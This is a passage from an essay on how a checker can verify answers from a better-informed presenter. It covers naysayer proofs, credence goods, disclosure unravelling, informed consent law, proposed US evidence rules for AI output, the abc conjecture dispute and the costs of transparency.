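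Suppose step 137 of a 200-step proof is wrong. A random sample of 20 steps would miss it nine times in ten, but an objector can name the step, and the network then has to check only that one. Seres and colleagues prove that such a short objection exists for every problem in NP. A computer can break the check of any proposed solution into small operations and record the result of each. If the record is wrong, at least one result doesn't match the inputs to its operation, and the objector only has to give that operation's number.

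Reitwiessner's scheme for disputed calculations can show that a result is wrong. A naysayer proof shows only that the presenter's proof is invalid, which removes a reason to believe the claim but gives no reason to reject it. Similarly, in Pollock's example, learning that a red lamp is shining on an object removes a reason to believe the object is red but doesn't show that it isn't.

The scheme works only if at least one honest person checks each proof and nobody can block or delay an objection past the deadline. If ten people could check each proof, and each independently did so 20% of the time, about 11% of proofs would go unchecked. On the network, these would look the same as proofs that people had checked and found correct, since nobody objects in either case.

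If presenters almost never post bad proofs, checkers will find almost nothing and may stop checking, as the buyer did in the earlier example. A reward for successful objections helps only if there are enough bad proofs to find. The network can require objectors to pay a deposit to discourage false alarms, but a large deposit may also put off honest objectors. Seres and colleagues leave the size of the deposits and the length of the challenge period to future research.

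The scheme can also fail by rejecting a correct proof, if somebody finds a way to make the network accept a false objection. This violates completeness but not soundness, and for the services that Seres and colleagues have in mind, it would cause delays without putting users' money at risk. The network could recover by going back to checking every proof in full.

### When the seller decides what the buyer needs

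All of these methods require the checker to know what the answer should achieve. A driver whose car won't start often doesn't know whether it needs a new part or just a loose wire reconnected. The mechanic tells her what it needs and then sells it to her, so he sets the requirement that his own work has to meet.

Economists call such services credence goods. A buyer may not know what she needed even after the seller has supplied it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with clothes, which she can inspect before paying, and wine, which she can judge after drinking it. The paper reports an experiment on credence goods with 936 participants.

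The seller can cheat a customer in three ways. He can do too little, so the problem remains. He can do too much, by fitting a part she doesn't need. Or he can do a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one.

Economic theory has two remedies, liability and verifiability. Liability means the seller must solve the problem, so he can't do too little. Verifiability means the buyer can confirm which treatment the seller provided, so he can't charge for a part he didn't fit, but it doesn't let her find out whether she needed the part.

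In theory, either remedy is enough to make the market efficient, meaning that buyers get the treatment they need without waste. With liability, the mechanic does the cheapest repair that works. He may still overcharge for it, but this only moves money from the buyer to him without wasting any parts.

Verifiability works less directly. Suppose reconnecting the wire costs the mechanic £20 and replacing the part costs £60. If he charges £50 and £90, he earns £30 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. If he charges £50 and £110, he earns £20 more by replacing the part, so a buyer who knows his costs should distrust him when he recommends it. In theory, buyers work this out from the prices, and sellers choose equal margins to win their trust.

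Dulleck and colleagues found that liability had a crucial effect on efficiency, while verifiability had at best a minor one. This may be because verifiability requires buyers and sellers to reason carefully about margins, while liability protects buyers who have never thought about them. The buyers could check what they had received but not the diagnosis, where the seller had the advantage, so the result doesn't show that checking is useless in general.

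It also doesn't show that liability gives buyers a fair price. Efficiency measures the trade's total value to both sides, so a seller who fixes the car but charges twice what he should can still count as efficient.

*The economics of credence goods* reports that letting sellers build a reputation had little influence. As with Levy's brake pads, even a satisfied customer may not know whether she needed the repair, so her recommendation is weak evidence that a mechanic is honest. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable.

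Real sellers have professional standards and reputations to protect, so they might behave better than participants in an experiment. In a field study published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with more free appointments were more likely to do so, which suggests that money played a part, though some may have made an honest mistake or had a lower threshold for drilling. The researchers also varied how well informed the patient seemed, which made no significant difference.

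The study's figure of a quarter is how often dentists recommend treatment to somebody healthy. A patient wants to know how often a recommendation is wrong, which can be different. Suppose that 70% of patients are healthy, and that dentists recommend treatment to a quarter of them and to everyone who needs it. Out of 1,000 patients, dentists would recommend treatment to 175 healthy ones and 300 others, so 37% of the recommendations would be unnecessary.

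If the treatment costs 500 francs and a second dentist would catch 80% of unnecessary recommendations, a second opinion is worth up to about 147 francs under the earlier cost rule. This assumes the second dentist won't be paid for the treatment. If he hopes to do the work, he has the same reason as the first dentist to recommend it.

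## What the stronger party owes the weaker one, and the limits of that duty

A patient who doubts a dentist's recommendation can pay for a second opinion. The first dentist could often save her the money by showing her the X-ray and pointing to what worries him. He already has the X-ray and knows where to look, so this would take him a minute or two. Four arguments support the claim that a presenter owes a checker this kind of help, and some justify asking for more than others do.

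### One explanation, many readers

Suppose an engineer spends ten hours writing up his calculations clearly, which saves half an hour for each of the 200 people who check them. His ten hours have saved a hundred. If the write-up takes him W hours and saves each of n checkers s hours, it saves time overall when

ns > W

With these figures, he needs more than 20 checkers. If an hour of his time is worth five of theirs, he needs more than 100. The argument is therefore strong for a published proof or public health advice, and weak for a report that one client will read.

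Even when the benefit to readers outweighs the engineer's effort, it doesn't follow that he should work for free. He does all the work and they get all the benefit, so it might be fairer for them to pay him.

### Knowing where the weak steps are

A presenter can say which parts of his answer he is least sure of with little work, and this is worth doing even for a single reader. If an argument has 200 steps and one is wrong, a checker who reads ten at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. If the presenter marks the ten steps he trusts least, and the error is among them 80% of the time, reading those ten instead raises her chance to 80%.

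A dishonest presenter will mark ten sound steps, and a checker who reads only those will never find the bad one. If she also reads ten of the other steps at random, she has an 81% chance of finding an honest presenter's error and about a 5% chance of finding one that a dishonest presenter has hidden. An honest presenter can also fail to mark an error he doesn't suspect. Kempe hadn't seen the flaw in his four-colour proof, so he could not have warned his readers about it.

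### Why silence looks suspicious

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why an honest presenter might offer a check without being forced to. Suppose used cars are worth anything from £0 to £10,000, with every value equally likely, and each seller has an inspection report proving his car's value. If nobody showed a report, buyers would pay the average of £5,000. Sellers with better cars would then gain by showing theirs. Buyers would realise that the remaining cars were worth only £2,500 on average, so anyone with a car worth more than that would show his report too. This continues until only the owner of a worthless car has no reason to show his report.

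Economists call this unravelling. If it always worked, honest presenters would offer checks out of self-interest, and checkers could treat silence as an admission. But it depends on several conditions.

The reports must be cheap to show and hard to fake, which may require penalties for false claims. If showing a report costs £1,000, sellers whose cars are worth less than £2,000 won't show one, and buyers will pay £1,000 for a car without a report.

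Buyers must also know that every seller has a report. Suppose a quarter of sellers have none, and their cars are as good on average as anyone else's. Sellers whose reports show a value below about £3,333 can then stay silent, because buyers can't tell them from sellers who have no report. Half of the silent sellers will be withholding a report.

Finally, buyers have to assume the worst when a seller stays silent, and people often don't. In a study published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the other players guessed too high. Alan Mathios found something similar in a study of supermarkets published in 2000. Before US law made nutrition labels compulsory, low-fat salad dressings already had them, but most fattier dressings did not.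 The fattiest dressings lost sales once every bottle had a label, so shoppers had evidently not assumed the worst about them before.

When a presenter offers no check, the checker should ask whether an honest presenter could have offered one. If someone claims to know the factors of 2^67 − 1 but won't reveal them, the refusal is suspicious, because anyone who had them could easily write them down. But someone who claims that no selection from sixty numbers adds up to a given total may be right and still have no short proof.

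### The person who lives with the result

A patient is entitled to decide whether to have an operation, because she lives with the damage if it goes wrong. She can't decide properly if the surgeon tells her only his conclusion. Suppose an operation would probably cure her back pain but has a 1% risk of paralysing her. Although the surgeon knows more than she does about the risk, he doesn't know better than she does whether the cure is worth it to her.

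This argument applies even when there is only one checker and the presenter is perfectly honest. But it gives the patient only a right to know the risk and how sure the surgeon is of it, not a right to follow the statistics behind it, and she can decline to be told. The argument is weaker in pure mathematics, where a reader usually loses little by believing a false theorem unless she builds on it.

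Sometimes the person who accepts an answer is not the one who will suffer if it is wrong. If a planning officer approves new houses because a consultant says the land won't flood, the future residents bear the risk. Being busy does not give the officer the right to waive the check on their behalf.

### Making an answer checkable

In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky argues that experts explain things badly because they expect their listeners to be only a step away from understanding. He traces this to our ancestors, who lived in bands of at most 200 people, had no writing, and shared their background knowledge. Someone who found an oasis only had to tell the others where it was, because they already knew what an oasis was.

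The evolutionary story is speculative, but Yudkowsky's advice doesn't depend on it. A clear argument starts from what the audience already knows or accepts. When an explanation fails, he says, the explainer has usually gone back one step when he needed to go back two or more. For example, a biologist can justify evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, but somebody who hasn't learned why scientists value simplicity will find this mildly interesting at best. The biologist may then wrongly conclude that the listener is stupid.

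Yudkowsky also warns presenters not to hint that they are a dozen steps ahead, because listeners will find it condescending. This may be good advice for winning people over, but it is bad advice for a presenter who wants them to check his answer. A checker who knows she is missing a dozen steps can learn them, find someone who knows them, or decide to rely on the presenter's reputation.

A presenter can also say what would show him to be wrong. An engineer who says that a wall is holding up the floor above might add that he assumes the joists rest on it, and that he is probably wrong if they run parallel to it. The homeowner can check this by lifting a floorboard, even if she can't do his calculations.

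Other parts of an answer will rest on trust, and the presenter should say which. In *Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommends that writers begin with a summary, show which considerations matter most to their conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. That support might be a careful reading of several studies, an expert's opinion that the writer can't assess, or an intuition built up over years. A reader can then check the claims that matter most and have the weakest support. A writer can still describe a quick skim as a careful reading, so a checker should look up a few sources herself.

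### One message for unequal readers

A presenter with a mixed audience may have to choose between an accurate message that some people can't follow and a simpler one that others will see is inaccurate. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, call this the expert/2-message problem, the reverse of Goldman's problem, in which a novice must choose between two experts. An expert who issued both messages would risk looking inconsistent.

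In their model, the source is honest and competent, but people differ in whether they trust it and whether they can follow a complex argument. People who trust the source accept a message unless they notice that it is inaccurate or can't understand it, in which case they ignore it. People who distrust the source ignore a message if they understand it and find no fault with it, and otherwise react against it.

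| Reader | Complex, accurate message | Simple, inaccurate message |
|---|---|---|
| Can follow it, trusts the source | Accepts | Ignores |
| Can follow it, distrusts the source | Ignores | Reacts against it |
| Can't follow it, trusts the source | Ignores | Accepts |
| Can't follow it, distrusts the source | Reacts against it | Ignores |

Suppose 30 out of 100 people can follow the complex message. Of those 30, 20 trust the source, as do 40 of the other 70. The complex message persuades 20 people and puts off 30, while the simple one persuades 40 and puts off 10. In this model, the simple message always does better when most people can't follow the complex one. Trust affects how well each message does, but not which one does better.

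The model measures how many people a message persuades, whether or not their new beliefs are accurate. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo acknowledge that this is in tension with experts' duty to be accurate, and suspect that simple messages could make sceptical people more suspicious in the long run.

The model also rests on the assumption that a simple message must be inaccurate, which often isn't true. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Spain and Italy made people wear masks at all times, even outdoors, while the United Kingdom required them only indoors. "Wear a mask indoors" is about as simple as "always wear a mask", and it is easier to defend when people ask why they need a mask while walking alone outside. An expert can often put a short, true statement first and the details underneath. Readers who can't follow the details can still show them to someone more knowledgeable.

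### What courts require

Courts must decide how much of an expert's reasoning to demand, even though judges and jurors are usually laypeople. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his illness partly on PCBs, chemicals used in electrical equipment. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses. Joiner was an adult with far less exposure than the mice, which had a different kind of cancer.

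The US Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions. It said courts need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert" (Latin for "he himself said it"). A judge may find that the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. She doesn't have to know what causes lung cancer to see that nobody has explained how the results in mice apply to Joiner.

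Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that her knowledge will help the judge or jury, and that her testimony rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added to the text that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been admitting testimony and leaving doubts about these requirements for the jury to weigh. Under the amended rule, the judge must make the side calling the expert show that her methods are reliable before the jury hears her.

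Rule 702 has a gap when nobody presents the answer as an expert. Police might offer the output of a facial recognition program through an officer who ran it but doesn't know how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, writes in an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

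Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* reproduces the version released for public comment in August 2025, which would have applied the standards of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. Most commenters thought this term was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover artificial intelligence instead, but decided not to release the new version for comment yet.

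Under the revised draft, a party would normally need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the committee thinks the judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert can explain how the system was trained and prove that it rarely makes mistakes.

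The rule is still not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reported that expert panels at a meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Less than three weeks after the meeting, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

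Judges are deciding what human experts must reveal about their use of AI. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a Connecticut case in which a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand over the prompts its expert had used, because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it. In a Texas case, 3M's expert, an engineer, turned over about 350 pages of his ChatGPT history, including a request to show how 3M was "0% at fault". Anyone deciding how far to trust his report would want to know that he had asked for its conclusion in advance.

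### What a doctor has to say

The leading British case on informing patients is *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't usually mention this risk because serious harm to the baby was rare. She also thought that most women who were told would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

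The UK Supreme Court ruled in Montgomery's favour, holding that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The obstetrician had not mentioned the risk because she expected her patients to choose differently from her, but that expectation was a good reason to tell them.

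The court made exceptions for emergencies and for information that would seriously harm the patient's health. It also said that a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she can't reasonably be expected to grasp. In *McCulloch v. Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court added that doctors use their professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable enough to mention. They need not discuss a treatment they consider unsuitable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support that view.

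Montgomery needed to know about the 9–10% risk, but not how researchers had arrived at that figure. Joiner's experts had to show a judge how they had reached their conclusion. A patient who wants to choose between treatments needs to be told the risks, as Montgomery should have been, while one who doubts the diagnosis needs an explanation of how the doctor reached it, like the one the judge wanted from Joiner's experts.

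### The abc conjecture

Mathematicians have a stricter custom than courts or doctors. Anyone who claims a theorem must give a proof that other mathematicians can check. The dispute over the abc conjecture is about whether a claimed proof meets that standard.

The conjecture is about whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, using each only once, and call the result R. Usually R is bigger than c. But in 3 + 125 = 128, the only primes involved are 2, 3 and 5, so R is 30 and c is much bigger. The conjecture states that large exceptions are rare. For any ε > 0, however small, only finitely many such sums have

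c > R^(1 + ε)

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted on his website a proof that relied on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. According to Phys.org's *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), the proof runs to 600 pages, and his reputation led many mathematicians to assume that it was sound and they only needed to catch up. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 didn't bring them much closer to understanding it. Mochizuki refused to attend and did little to clarify his work.

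In March 2018 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that the proof fails at one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki's theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects, including the line of real numbers, and this step compares sizes measured on different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that the ways of translating between copies are inconsistent, because they differ by factors of 1, 4, 9 and so on.

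Suppose a traveller gets $1.30 for a pound at one counter, but four times as much if she changes it into euros first. She can't compare prices in London and New York until somebody settles on one rate. Scholze and Stix argued that Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture has a similar inconsistency, and that once its translations are made consistent, the inequality he needs becomes trivial and proves nothing about the conjecture.

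Mochizuki replied that his proof had no gap and that the apparent one came from Scholze and Stix's attempts to simplify it. He objected that they had treated copies as identical when his theory has to keep them apart. This could be a good answer, since a checker who simplifies an argument may remove the part that makes it work. But the most helpful reply would have been a small example in which keeping the copies apart changes the result, because Scholze and Stix could have checked it without accepting the rest of the theory.

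In 2020 a journal published by Mochizuki's own institute accepted the proof. He is the journal's editor-in-chief, though the other editors said he took no part in the decision. The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* quotes Masaki Kashiwara, who headed the team that examined the work, as saying that its many new notions had made it hard to understand. Scholze said his view was "unchanged". Outsiders learned that the referees were satisfied, but not how they had answered Scholze's objection.

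Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has since tried to repair the argument. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that the distinct structures Mochizuki needs do exist, but that Mochizuki's work doesn't provide a way to exhibit them. Joshi says that his theory does, and that it includes Mochizuki's as a special case. To shorten the inferential distance, Joshi (2025) begins *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* by telling readers which standard material to learn first, and in what order. Mochizuki and Scholze, who disagree on most of this dispute, had already both rejected his approach in 2024.

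Mochizuki now hopes that Lean, the proof assistant OpenAI used for its theorems, will help. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026), a preliminary progress report from April, presents Lean as a way to communicate the theory as well as verify it. The report includes skeletal code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12. This is the right step to work on, but skeletal code doesn't answer the objection.

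Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most mathematicians in the field still consider the conjecture open and the theory flawed. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto University, is organising an international research year for 2027–2028. He hopes it will lead to new collaborations, including on approaches that avoid the disputed theory.

The difficulty of reading the proof doesn't fully explain the deadlock. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. His proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too much for anyone to read. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in it a day later. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*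 reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt considers it extremely likely to be correct, though no human understands it yet.

Mochizuki has explained more than Alpöge, but so far he has given his critics nothing they can check. He has met them and written long replies, so he has not ignored his duty. But he is asking others to accept a theorem, and his critics have told him exactly which step they are stuck on, so it is up to him to get them past it. Until he does, they have no proof to accept, though the conjecture may still be true.

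### When a presenter can't show his reasons

Some experts can't explain how they know something. An experienced nurse may see that a baby is seriously ill before she can say which signs she noticed, and it would be foolish to ignore her until she can.

The official note to Rule 702 sensibly requires witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how they applied it to the facts. The nurse could say that she has looked after thousands of newborns and that babies with this colour and cry usually turned out to be ill. If she can't say even that much, somebody can compare her past warnings with what happened to the babies.

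The same approach works for a machine that nobody can explain, but it takes many cases. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 independent tests, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time. After 30 perfect results, the same standard rules out only error rates above about 10%. The tests also have to resemble the case at hand. Furman's committee would have judges consider this and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

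Other answers have no short check, and a presenter can't owe what he can't produce. He can still say so and describe how he searched. Sometimes he can also prove a weaker claim. A haulier who can't prove that his 900-kilometre route is the shortest may be able to prove that no route is shorter than 870 kilometres. His customer then knows that a better route could save at most 30 kilometres, which may be all she needs. If he has to choose a longer route to get a proof, the extra distance is a legibility tax, and the customer should decide whether the proof is worth it.

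A presenter may also have a good reason to keep details secret. A biologist who warns that a common technique could make a virus more dangerous shouldn't prove it by publishing the instructions, and a doctor can't support her advice by handing out other patients' records. Both can show the details privately to someone the audience trusts. This only helps if the presenter doesn't control the choice of that person, since a dishonest presenter will pick a friend.

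Secrecy is an easy excuse, especially for companies, so a presenter who withholds something should explain why and withhold no more than that reason requires. For AI evidence, Furman's committee would have judges consider whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to the system, for example through research licences. A developer can allow such access without publishing its code. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed requiring parties to disclose which AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

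### Reasons that outsiders can follow

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a more troubling objection. Onora O'Neill had argued that demands for transparency encourage deception, because experts invent reasons that the public will accept. Nguyen thinks that honest experts might do even more damage, because if they have to justify everything to outsiders, they may stop acting on reasons that only experts can understand.

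Suppose a charity's staff know from long experience that training midwives well saves more lives than anything else they could do. Donors can't judge the quality of the training, but they can count blankets. If the staff have to justify their spending to donors, they may buy blankets instead. Fewer mothers would then survive, even though the staff told donors the truth about everything they did.

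Nguyen accepts that transparency also exposes corruption and bias, so the question is when its benefits outweigh its harms. Suppose that honest experts make the right decision 95% of the time if they can use all their knowledge, and corrupt ones only 50% of the time. Suppose also that both groups are right 85% of the time if they must justify their decisions to the public. Requiring justification then improves decisions overall if more than about 22% of the experts are corrupt, and makes them worse if fewer are. Outsiders often can't tell which is true of a given field.

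One reply is that experts could justify themselves to other experts instead of the public. The charity could let experienced midwives from elsewhere inspect its training and report to the donors. This lets experts rely on reasons that outsiders can't follow, but it doesn't help if the whole profession shares the same bias, as Goldman feared.

Another reply is to let experts use their own judgement and publish their results, but this can also distort their decisions. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but evidently not enough to stop doctors from avoiding the riskiest ones.
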